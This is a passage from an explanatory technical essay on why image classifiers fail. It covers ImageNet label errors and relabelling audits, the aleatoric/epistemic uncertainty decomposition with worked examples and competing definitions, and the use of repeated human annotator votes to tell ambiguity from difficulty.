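These failures look like clear cases where the picture settles the answer and models still get it wrong. The picture is the same when a model counts the mugs correctly on one try and miscounts them on the next. The top five models solved every family when given four tries, which would be hard to do by luck, though a lucky guess could explain a single success. Their success also makes it unlikely that many of the official answers are wrong, because several models would then have to give the same wrong answer.

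### Images that every model gets wrong

Intermittent failure suggests that the image contains the answer. It is less clear what to make of an image that every model gets wrong every time. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven image classifiers chosen to differ as much as possible in design and training, yet they failed on largely the same images. Label errors aside, 46.0% of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers keep for testing, were "trivial", meaning that at least ten of the eleven models got them right. Another 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that at least ten got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could show much difference between models.

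People shown a trivial and an impossible image side by side picked the one that was easier for a neural network 81.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a follow-up experiment, eight people described 100 images of each sort. The impossible ones more often showed objects of several categories, lacked a main subject or presented things in an odd way. The models averaged 64% accuracy on images with a clear main category and 37% on images without one.

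Two of those three features need not make a picture hard to recognise, although the word "impossible" suggests extreme difficulty. As with the photograph of the desk and the coffee mug, the models may recognise everything in a crowded picture and still miss the one label that the test accepts. But an odd viewpoint does make an object hard to recognise. The people who guessed so well may have noticed that something was off about a picture without deciding what it was.

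Meding and colleagues' treatment of label errors is also out of date. They relied on errors that software had flagged, about 6% of the validation images, and concluded that wrong labels played only a minor part. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake that a few of the best models made on a part of ImageNet where several labels can count as correct. Nearly half were not mistakes, about 40% were obviously wrong to the reviewers, and roughly a tenth fit neither description. From the obvious mistakes, they made a set of 68 images on which a good model should be nearly perfect, but the best models of 2022 were far from it.

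In the most thorough audit so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel the whole validation set, with models suggesting objects they might have overlooked. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of ImageNet's thousand categories. An earlier relabelling of 625 of the categories, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), gave similar figures, with about 40% of images having several valid labels and 5% having none. Under the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points for conventional classifiers and by 5 to 6 points for chatbot-style models that accept images.

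Some of the corrections raise the same problem as the van. ImageNet had labelled one photograph of a snake as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost identical to the North American sidewinder to anyone but an expert. The annotators chose sidewinder after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. This may be a hard image for an expert who can see the difference in the scales, but anyone else needs evidence from outside the picture, like the collection day that changes the odds on a rubbish bag.

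At first, the annotators also marked every object they could find, including things only a few dozen pixels across that they could recognise from context alone. A pale blur at the bottom of someone's leg is very likely a sock, for example, but that judgement comes almost entirely from prior knowledge about what people wear. The labels came to depend on how hard each annotator chose to look, so Volkov and colleagues told them to label only what stands out at first viewing. Toys and reflections in mirrors needed rules too, and the team added tags for them during the work.

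In November 2026, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used labels of this quality to check the images that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels all got wrong. There were 1,892 such images. Of the 1,833 on which the annotators had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11%, or 204 images, fit what one would expect of difficult pictures, because they had one labelled object and a correct label, and none of the 66 models named anything actually present.

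The share of wrong labels among missed images rises as the test gets stricter. One common classifier misses a quarter of the set, and 28% of those images have a wrong label. Guo found that each halving of the number of remaining images multiplies this share by roughly 1.4. Models hardly ever "solve" an image with a false label, so adding more models removes the merely difficult images much faster than the mislabelled ones. When Guo applied a rule that left 10.8% of the images, 41% of those had wrong labels. Meding and colleagues' impossible images made up a similar share of the set, so many of them may be labelling mistakes that the software had not caught, though the models were different and some errors had already been removed.

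The 61% is uncertain because it depends on which relabelling one trusts. An earlier relabelling, in which people accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed, gives 69%, and the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Some of the 204 remaining pictures may also lack the evidence to settle the answer. Annotators worked through related categories in batches, so someone relabelling a batch of snakes already expected a snake. A viewer without that hint might be unable to name the animal however long they looked.

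Even so, the result is enough to show that difficulty can't be inferred from a score alone. An image that every model gets wrong may have a false label, several good answers, too little evidence or an answer that is hard to see. Low human accuracy can also have different causes, since people fail even on clear pictures when they see them for only 17 milliseconds. Separating the causes requires something besides the score, such as more viewing time, another frame, a label check or independent votes, and each of these can mislead in a different way.

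Two test sets built from models' failures show how much human checking can matter. ImageNet-Hard kept pictures that CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Researchers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the remaining images from ImageNet have no correct answer among the accepted labels. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear, single-object pictures from those a classifier had failed on. Guo's audit, which relied on one annotator who did not see the original labels, estimated that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same share as in ordinary ImageNet. The human selection is probably part of the reason, but the classifier also had only 200 categories to choose from, and Guo found that this restriction lets fewer label errors through.

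## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and how they relate to ambiguity and difficulty

A team of trained annotators had to work out why 66 classifiers had all failed on the same picture. Many researchers hope to get part of the answer from the models themselves, by splitting a model's uncertainty into an aleatoric part (from the Latin *alea*, for dice) and an epistemic part (from the Greek word for knowledge). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions, whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Somebody who speaks no Swahili might put each answer at 50% in both cases, but looking in a dictionary would settle the question about the word and not the one about the coin.

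### Two ways to reach the same forecast

An ordinary image classifier gives one probability for each label, such as 50% for "person", but these probabilities don't show where the uncertainty comes from. To find out, researchers compare the predictions of several models for the same image. The models all fit the training data reasonably well, and researchers often produce them by training the same network several times from different random starting points.

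The comparison uses entropy, which measures how far a forecast is from being certain. For a yes-or-no question where the probability of yes is p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, about 0.08 bits at 99% or 1%, and zero when the answer is certain. The standard decomposition, which Depeweg and colleagues proposed in 2018, is

H(average forecast) = average of H(each model's forecast) + I(label; model)

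The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the models' averaged forecast. The aleatoric term is the average of the models' separate entropies, which is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right. The last term, the epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, or how much learning which model is right would help predict the label. In practice, researchers compute it by subtracting the aleatoric term from the total.

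Suppose every model gives a probability of 0.5 that the image shows a person. The average forecast is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic term is 0. Now suppose half of the models give 0.99 and the other half give 0.01. The average forecast and the total uncertainty are unchanged, but each model is nearly certain, with an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic.

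| Forecasts of the plausible models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

The bottom row describes someone who knows nothing about how a coin is weighted. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the same case to show that averaging hides ignorance, since this person forecasts heads at 50%, just like someone who knows the coin is fair. The decomposition distinguishes the two people, but it strangely attributes most of the ignorant person's uncertainty to chance.

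The two terms always add up to the total because the calculation defines one of them as the total minus the other. Every number in the calculation comes from the models' own forecasts, so if the models are wrong about the street, the split can be wrong too.

### Testing the obvious match on three scenes

Ambiguous inputs have aleatoric uncertainty, and hard inputs have epistemic uncertainty, only in some cases. The shape behind the van fits this pattern if the models are well trained. They will then all give the correct posterior for one frame, 0.5, and the decomposition will give 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty.

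But a detector may have seen only a few half-hidden shapes in training. Half of its networks might then put the probability for this one at 0.9 and the others at 0.1, and the decomposition would give 0.47 bits of aleatoric and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, although the frame is just as ambiguous as before. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, explain this with a remark by Hüllermeier and colleagues that someone who is epistemically uncertain is also uncertain about how much aleatoric uncertainty there is.

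For the woman in the dark coat, the correct posterior of 99.6% leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty. If half of a detector's networks classify her as a person and the other half classify her as a post, the decomposition will correctly label almost all of the detector's uncertainty as epistemic.

This can go wrong in two ways. The networks might all give her 0.5 because they have learned to give middling probabilities on every dark image. The decomposition would then report a full bit of aleatoric uncertainty, even though the pixels clearly show a woman. Or the networks might all give her 0.01 because they have learned that dark upright shapes are posts. The total uncertainty would then be only 0.08 bits, and the detector would miss her with almost no uncertainty of either kind.

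Human difficulty doesn't fit well under epistemic uncertainty either. The hurried labeller who mistakes the woman for a post already knows what a pedestrian looks like in the dark, so a thousand more examples wouldn't help him much.

The man on the side of the bus is a different case. Suppose annotators were loosely told to mark every person, and they boxed half of the posters in the training images. A good set of models will then predict a 0.5 probability that the next poster is boxed, and the decomposition will yield 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. This accurately forecasts what the next annotator will do. But adding one sentence to the labelling guide would remove the whole bit, even though aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible.

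### What the split depends on

These failures all occur because "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe the modeller's options as much as the world. The engineering paper *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree, and add that the distinction is meaningful only once we fix the inputs, the possible labels, the family of models and the process that generates the data.

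*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variation in the outcome that remains once the inputs are given, so the amount depends on which inputs are measured. If someone knows only that a die is fair, all their uncertainty about a throw is aleatoric. If instruments could record the die's starting position and every rotation and movement, its final face would be predictable and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain, even though the die behaves the same way in both cases.

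The van works like the die. With one frame, the uncertainty was 1 bit. Using the invented likelihoods from before, the second frame shows movement 21% of the time, which leaves 0.28 bits, and no movement 79% of the time, which leaves 0.96 bits. The average is 0.81 bits, so waiting half a second removes, on average, nearly a fifth of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues also prove that an extra variable can increase uncertainty in a particular case, though never on average. For example, if a shape that looked 5% likely to be a person then moved, the probability would rise to about 51%, leaving the car more uncertain than before.

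Measuring an additional variable can lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs has more to learn. *JUCAL* describes this trade-off, as do Hüllermeier and Waegeman. For example, a company that mounts a second camera across the street starts with almost no pictures from the two cameras together. Its networks may disagree about the combined view for some time, even though that view contains more evidence about what is behind the van.

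Some physicists would disagree with the idea that randomness is always relative to a list of measurements. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts the idea for dice but distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible in practice, given a chosen model, from uncertainty built into a fundamental theory. That distinction matters for particle physics but not for street scenes, since whatever is behind the van is already there. What is there is a matter of chance only in the sense that the car passes many vans and a single frame does not show which sort this one is.

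Changing the labels can remove uncertainty, just as adding a sensor can. The woman who waits at the lights with one foot on the road might split annotators evenly between "pedestrian" and "rider". If the developers merge the two into a single class of people outside vehicles, the uncertainty about her label disappears, but the merged label may not be enough for the car to predict her next movement.

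The choice of model family matters too, though it is easy to confuse with the choice of inputs. Suppose a detector first shrinks every camera image to a quarter of its width and height. The woman, 35 pixels tall in the original, is now about nine pixels tall, and no amount of training will let the detector tell her from a post. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the small image counts as the input, because the evidence is missing from it. But if the camera image counts as the input, the evidence was there and the developers chose a family of models that discards it.

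Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that errors from choosing too weak a model family essentially disappear with modern neural networks, which can represent almost any relation. Gruber and colleagues object that this assumes the relevant variables are all present and measured without error. The shrinking detector supports their objection, since making its network more flexible would not restore the lost pixels. When judging whether a car should have seen the woman, it makes sense to treat whatever its sensors recorded as the input.

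### More data from the same place

Even when everything else is fixed, the phrase "reducible with more data" is unclear because more data can come from different places. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small example in which this vagueness leads to a contradiction. Inputs come from two regions, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each label in region 0 is a fair coin toss independent of J, while every label in region 1 equals J. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

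In an invented case, a company collects all its photographs in one country, where half the figures in orange jackets at roadworks are workers and half are mannequins. It is about to start driving in a second country, where the figures are either all workers or all mannequins, depending on a law the company hasn't heard of. The law is the hidden bit, and the company would learn nothing about it from a million more photographs taken at home.

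Young's proof takes only a few steps.

1. Without any information about J, the best forecast for a label in region 1 is 50/50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.
2. Anyone who knew J would know the label. The aleatoric term is therefore zero, and the mutual information makes up the whole bit. By the standard measure, all of the uncertainty is epistemic.
3. The training data are independent of J, so the result is the same with ten examples or ten billion.
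4. A common definition says that epistemic uncertainty is the part that goes away with more training data. Young quotes a well-known phrasing from a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". By this definition, the uncertainty in the example is not epistemic.
5. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, it must then be aleatoric. But step 2 showed that the aleatoric part is zero.

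So no division of uncertainty into two parts can satisfy both the standard measure and this definition. Yet a single labelled example from region 1, or one look at roadworks in the second country, removes all the uncertainty.

Young specifies which data are meant and uses three categories. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains for someone who knows J. *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty goes away with unlimited further examples from the same source as the training data. *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty goes away only if someone collects data in a different way.

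| Uncertainty | What reduces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Neither kind of extra training data | The shape behind the van, in one frame |
| Sample-reducible | More training data from the same source | The woman at dusk, if one training image in twenty shows a road at dusk |
| Mechanism-reducible | Training data from a different source | The woman at dusk, if the company only ever records by day |

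The woman belongs in two rows because the pixels and the definition show only that she is a hard input. To find out what would help the detector recognise her, we also need to know how the company collects its images. A real case won't be as clean as the construction, where the training data contain no relevant information, because a network trained only on daytime images still learns something useful for dusk.

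Young deals with some of this by weakening the assumptions. If labels in region 1 match J only 90% of the time, the epistemic term is 0.53 bits, and no amount of data from region 0 reduces it. Ten labelled examples from region 1 are enough to bring it below 0.01 bits. If a small share of the ordinary training data comes from region 1, more data will eventually help, but the number of examples required is inversely proportional to that share. If one image in a million comes from region 1, the first hundred thousand images barely help. Uncertainty that would go away with enough data may therefore never go away in a particular project.

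The theorem is about where training examples come from, so it applies to the van only by analogy. In Young's scheme the van's uncertainty is aleatoric, because someone who had learned everything there is to learn about vans, people and rubbish bags would still be at 50%. A second camera across the street adds evidence about this particular scene, whereas the theorem concerns training data from a new source. In both cases, one observation of a new kind achieves what any number of the old kind can't. For the van, more frames from the same camera can't help, but a view from across the street can.

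A sensor can also change the kind of uncertainty without reducing it. Young gives a formal example with two independent bits, which an imaginary detector can illustrate. Its light is supposed to come on when a person is behind a van, but there is an even chance that the manufacturer wired it backwards. Before anyone looks at the light, knowing the wiring wouldn't help, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a person is there is all aleatoric. After the light comes on, the chance of a person is still 50%, but checking the wiring would now reveal the answer, so the whole bit has become epistemic.

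Young expects the reply that nobody takes the definition literally, and that "reducible" means reducible by some data. That reading makes the definition defensible, but anyone who uses it then has to name the data, which is Young's point. Young adds that software often implements the literal version even if its designers would not defend it. Some systems automatically request more data of the same sort whenever the epistemic estimate is high, and one well-known estimator has a formula in which epistemic uncertainty must fall as the data grow. The argument is strong against systems like these, but weaker against a researcher who uses mutual information to measure disagreement between models and makes no claim about how to remove it.

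### Competing definitions

Young compares one measure with one definition, but researchers use many more of both. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought. Epistemic uncertainty may be the number of models that fit the data, how much those models disagree about the output, how far an input lies from the training examples, or what remains of the total uncertainty after subtracting the aleatoric part. Aleatoric uncertainty may be the error that the best model in a chosen family would still make with unlimited data, or it may be the variation in the true labels at each input, which excludes error from choosing too simple a family. The last school, which follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, treats both words as a way for practitioners to tell each other which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

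Different definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give different results for the same learner. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one that gives a probability of 0 and one that gives a probability of 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the models, it is at its maximum of one bit. If it means the number of models still in the running, it is close to its minimum. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen.

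Both extreme answers are reasonable because they answer different questions. The disagreement measure captures the fact that this learner's forecast is useless today. But one more observation will show which model is right, so in another sense the learner has almost finished. By contrast, someone who knows nothing about how a coin is weighted has only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty by the mutual-information measure, but needs many tosses to learn the weighting.

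There is a similar dispute about aleatoric uncertainty. Fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve leaves some error, however much data one collects. One school calls that error aleatoric because more data can't remove it, while another objects that fitting a curve would. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that people may stop trying to reduce an uncertainty once they have called it aleatoric. With the shrinking detector, for example, an engineer who considers only that family of models could truthfully report that more training won't help, without mentioning that a network working on the full image would have found the pedestrian.

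Researchers also disagree about whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a straight line with random noise around it. The width of the interval in which a new observation should fall depends on both the noise and the uncertainty about where the line runs, but it is not the sum of a term for each, because the noise multiplies the rest of the formula. The entropy decomposition adds up exactly, but only because of how it defines its terms. Estimates from real networks also may not separate the two terms well, and they often rise and fall together.

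*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes the confusion to researchers having only two words for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" has come to mean the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data, the uncertainty a model would have after training on unlimited data, and the average entropy in the standard formula. These can coincide in special cases, but in general they differ. The paper also argues that mutual information is only an estimate, based on the model's present beliefs, of how far its uncertainty would eventually fall, and that this estimate can be badly off when the model has seen little data.

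The paper proposes starting from a decision instead. Someone has to choose an action without knowing the truth, and each combination of action and truth carries a penalty, called the loss. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action. This definition gives the variance when the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the action is to give a probability forecast and the loss is the standard logarithmic one. The reducible part is how much the expected loss would fall with unlimited further data. Calculating it requires specifying the losses, the learning method, and the policy for gathering data.

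Applied to the van, this approach shows that the second frame helps a labeller but doesn't help the car with one particular decision, a difference that entropy alone would hide. A labeller who has to choose between "person" and "not a person" will be wrong half the time with one frame, but the expected error rate falls to 31% with the second. Now suppose that for the car, slowing down for nothing carries a loss of 1 and driving on when someone is there carries a loss of 100. After one frame the car should slow down, with an expected loss of 0.5. The second frame puts the chance of a person at either 95% or 38%. The car should slow down in both cases, so the expected loss is still 0.5.

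### Keeping the words and stating the frame

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends replacing the old terms with this decision-based account. Kirchhof and colleagues take a less drastic view in their blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, saying the words are useful for conveying roughly what someone is trying to do, as long as the speaker then defines exactly what they mean. Engineers who calculate the reliability of structures have worked this way for years. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* keeps both terms and asks only that people be very clear about their assumptions. In its example of wind on a building, the gusts are aleatory, but engineers estimate their strength from limited records, so the figure for the aleatory part is itself epistemically uncertain. Similarly, the 50% at the van is only as good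 as somebody's knowledge of what people and rubbish bags look like from behind a van.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, also keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but define them relative to the available experiments. They count uncertainty as epistemic if one of those experiments could reduce it. The uncertainty about the van would therefore be epistemic for a car with a second camera and aleatoric for a car without one, and both classifications would be correct.

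The best case for keeping the terms seems to be that the disputes over the three scenes largely go away once the frame is explicit. "The van is aleatoric" is too vague to be true or false, but it is true that, given one image from this camera, the labels *person* and *not a person*, and any amount of further training data, the uncertainty about the van is aleatoric. This longer version also shows what someone would have to change to reduce the uncertainty. It is clumsy, but most of it could go in the caption of a results table.

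Uncertainty about an unsettled category is hard to classify even with the frame stated. Someone might call the uncertainty about the poster epistemic, since the guide's author could clear it up. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take this view of ambiguous questions to chatbots, and they criticise other researchers for calling such ambiguity aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking users what they meant. This view works when the user already has a meaning in mind, and it works for the poster if the guide's author had one in mind too. It doesn't work for legged tadpoles or cyclists with one foot on the ground, where the author has to make up a rule.

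The uncertainty isn't aleatoric in any helpful sense either. For a labeller who has every fact about the woman at the lights and knows that the guide doesn't cover her, nothing about the scene is random.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses a third term, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables, categories and family of models are adequate. It argues that no analysis within a frame can remove that doubt, because every such analysis assumes the frame. This is closer to the problem of the unsettled category, but not quite the same, because the labeller can see that the guide is inadequate and so isn't in doubt about it.

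If annotators split evenly on cyclists like the woman at the lights, a good model trained on the guide's labels will still assign her 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, the same as it assigns to the shape behind the van. Both numbers describe what the next annotator is likely to write, but the van's also describes the chance that someone is about to step into the road.

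## Using repeated human judgments to tell ambiguity from difficulty

Anyone can check a forecast of what the next annotator will write by asking more annotators. Most image collections store only one label for each object, which is too few for this check.

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected enough answers per image to show disagreement that a single label hides. They used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels on a side. Each image belongs to one of ten categories, such as cat, frog or truck. The researchers wanted small, blurry pictures because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. Each of 2,571 online workers sorted 200 images into the ten categories, with no time limit but with instructions to be quick and accurate. Every twenty trials, an obvious image tested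 their attention, and the researchers dropped the 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these right. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 answers, an average of 51 per image.

*Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on average, about 95% of the answers for an image match the most popular one. But among the images labeled "cat" in CIFAR-10, the share of people who chose "cat" ranges from 100% to 4%, and for some of these images most people chose "dog", "frog" or "deer".

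Peterson and colleagues also trained eight kinds of neural network on the share of votes each label received, instead of a single label per image. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a less similar set, where the deer category might include a gazelle. The networks were also much less confident when they were wrong. The gains in accuracy are small, but they suggest that the minority votes contain some information about the images and aren't just carelessness.

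Workers had no "can't tell" button, so someone who saw only a brown smudge still had to pick a category. An even split between cat and dog could therefore mean that the smudge looks like both, or that everybody guessed. The released data could help a little, since TensorFlow's *cifar10 h* page lists an annotator number, a reaction time and a position in the sequence for each answer. These could be used to check whether the odd answers to an image came from people who were rushing.

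### How much a vote count can show

*Human-in-the-loop* (Hechinger, Koller and colleagues, 2023) treats the votes on an image as random draws from hidden shares, roughly the proportions of all possible annotators who would give each answer. It does not assume that the image has one true label. One of its examples is sorting satellite images into climate zones, where trained experts often disagree.

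A small sample says little about the hidden share. With n votes, of which a proportion v are for "pedestrian", a hidden share s is compatible with the votes, by the usual 95% standard, if

|v − s| ≤ 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

Solving this for the smallest and largest s gives the ranges in the table.

| Votes for "pedestrian" | Observed share | Compatible hidden shares |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 55% | 28% to 79% |
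| 28 of 51 | 55% | 41% to 68% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 51 of 51 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

After a 6 to 5 vote for "pedestrian", the share of all people who would give that answer could be anywhere from just over one in four to nearly four in five. Even with 51 votes split about as closely, it would be unclear which answer most people would give. Halving the range takes about four times as many votes, and estimating an evenly split share to within five percentage points takes nearly 400. A unanimous vote can also hide disagreement. If one person in five would call the figure a rubbish bag, eleven people will still all say "pedestrian" about 9% of the time.

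One way to avoid reading too much into the votes is to keep the range of plausible vote shares for each answer. Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) do this in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* for questions about objects in car-camera images. They start by treating every combination of shares as equally likely, then update those probabilities with each answer. They also let annotators answer "can't solve", and estimate separately how many people can answer the question and how their answers split.

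Their ambiguity score runs from 0 to 1 and gives "can't solve" answers extra weight. On a yes-or-no question, an object scores 0.4 if 80% of people say yes and 20% say no. If the 20% say "can't solve" instead, it scores 0.6. The researchers chose this weighting because they believe even a few such answers are strong evidence of ambiguity. This assumption is reasonable, but someone who looked too briefly at the woman in the dark coat might also press "can't solve".

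More votes can't remove this problem. Even with a million annotators, the woman at dusk and the cyclist with one foot down might both have a hidden share of exactly 55%. We would know precisely how much people disagree about each image, but the votes wouldn't show that one of them has a correct answer.

### Eleven votes for every box

A street photograph contains many objects, so annotators have to find them before anyone can vote on them. Penquitt and colleagues built a process for doing both on two collections of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of everyday scenes, COCO and Pascal VOC.

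1. Marking: annotators put a point on every object that might belong to a given category. Three people went over each image in turn, each adding what the earlier ones had missed. The instructions told them to mark anything they were unsure of.
2. Boxing: one annotator drew a tight box around each marked object, and another checked it.
3. Voting: eleven annotators saw the box with a suggested category and accepted it, picked another or pressed "can't solve". An answer took about two seconds on average.
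4. Extra votes: unclear boxes got eleven more answers, with the categories in random order. If anyone had pressed "can't solve", a further round could bring the total to 33. Merging duplicate boxes took some objects to 44.

About half of the boxes in KITTI and COCO, and 92% in Cityscapes, kept their original eleven votes. The extra votes took longer to collect because people are slower to judge unclear objects.

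Annotators work faster when shown a suggested label, but they tend to accept it. To measure this bias, the researchers had eleven annotators label samples of 1,000 objects without suggestions, which took about twice as long. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested category got 90% of the votes when annotators saw the suggestion and 73% when they didn't. In Pascal VOC the figures were 92% and 85%. KITTI showed no such bias.

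The researchers then corrected the votes, using whichever of several methods best reproduced the unprompted answers. The simplest multiplies the suggested category's share by a fixed factor, one half for Pascal VOC, and rescales all the shares to add up to one. A box with 8 of 11 votes for the suggestion goes from 73% to 57%, and one with 10 of 11 goes from 91% to 83%. A box with 11 of 11 stays at 100% because there are no other votes to scale up, so this method can't correct the votes when all eleven people went along with a wrong suggestion. Overall, the correction removed a little over half of the excess for Pascal VOC and COCO's kitchen objects.

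The new labels contain 60% more objects than the originals in KITTI, 40% more in COCO, 9% more in Pascal VOC and 5% more in Cityscapes. Part of the increase comes from a change in labelling convention. For example, the number of carrots in COCO went from 371 to 2,039, largely because the original labellers had often boxed only some of the carrots in a pile, or put one box around all of them.

Detectors' scores changed a lot when the new labels replaced KITTI's original ones. RT-DETR, which the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 out of 100. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and had not been trained on those labels, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The comparison used only objects on which at least 80% of the votes agreed, so ambiguity can't explain these changes. A more likely explanation is that RT-DETR had learned which objects KITTI's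 labellers usually left out.

### Scoring a detector against a split vote

The usual score for a detector is average precision. A tester ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each point, recall is the share of reference objects found so far, and precision is the share of boxes so far that match a reference object of the right category. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall.

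This score does not reflect split votes. Suppose 60% of annotators call someone a pedestrian and 40% call her a rider. If the reference label is "pedestrian", a detector that gives that label a probability of 95% gets the same credit for her box as one that gives it 55%.

Penquitt and colleagues replace precision with similarity to the votes. For each box, they take the detector's probabilities and the annotators' shares and calculate one minus the distance between them. With only two categories, the distance is simply the difference between the two probabilities for either one. So the confident detector has a similarity of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 and the other one 0.95. They compare a box that matches no object with certain "background", and they rank the boxes by entropy, the most certain first. After k boxes, the average similarity is

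S(k) = (similarity of box 1 + … + similarity of box k) / k

and the final score, called average similarity, is the area under the curve of S(k) against recall.

The six detectors tested did not match people well. On COCO, when a detector had found the right object, its probabilities differed from the annotators' shares by an average of 25 to 75 percentage points, depending on the detector. Average precision had almost no correlation with this distance (−0.02), while the new score had a correlation of −0.58. On another measure of distance, the detectors' probabilities for the objects they found on COCO were 0.26 to 0.63 away from the human votes, while answers given with and without a suggestion were typically about 0.1 apart.

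Some of that gap may come from the conversion. Most of the detectors give each category a separate score, so the researchers had to adjust the scores and construct a probability for "background". It is also unclear whether detectors should aim to match people. If annotators spend two seconds on the woman at dusk and four of eleven call her a post, a detector that is 99% sure she is a person has classified her correctly from the image, but it will score only about 0.65. The same confidence about the shape behind the van would be a fault. Average similarity can't distinguish these two cases because it measures agreement with annotators under the conditions in which they worked.

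### Why people disagree, and when agreement misleads

Schmarje and colleagues separate annotators' mistakes, which are recoverable, from ambiguity that comes from subjective interpretation, vague instructions or poor images. However, they use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms because they often can't distinguish the causes in the data. Across their ten collections, average agreement with the majority ranges from 95% for CIFAR-10H down to 65% for photographs of pigs' tails, which knowledgeable workers graded by severity of injury. Agreement that low could mean that the injuries are hard to see, or that nobody has settled the boundaries between grades.

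Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate some causes of disagreement between labels. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) sorted webcam images of Mount Fuji by how visible the mountain was (perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured), with another label for unusable frames. One of them labelled 232 frames in May 2025 and again in August, and changed 54% of the labels. Differences between people can't explain those changes. Only 161 frames got one of the four visibility labels both times, so some changes may have involved the "unusable" label. Of those 161, 94% stayed the same or moved by one step.

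The student volunteers who labelled the rest of the images differed from this annotator more systematically. When the annotator had called a frame "cloudy", the students called it "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21% of the time. The written definitions required "substantial cloud overlap" for "cloudy" and a mountain "mostly or entirely hidden" for "obscured", which left room for disagreement. When the researchers merged the four labels into good and poor visibility, agreement with the reference annotator rose from 49% to 90%. Merging categories cannot lower agreement, so the increase alone doesn't show that the finer labels were meaningless.

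Chew and colleagues tried to measure several causes of variation in judgments at once, using text rather than images. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they judged whether their own and each other's answers and reasons made sense. The researchers fitted mixed-effects models to estimate how much of the variation came from the sentence pairs, the annotators and repeated trials.

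When "error" meant departing from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, and a typical annotator's error rate rose from roughly 6% to 35%. This difference is partly due to how the researchers defined ambiguity. They counted an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one answer to it, and people naturally depart from the consensus more often on such items.

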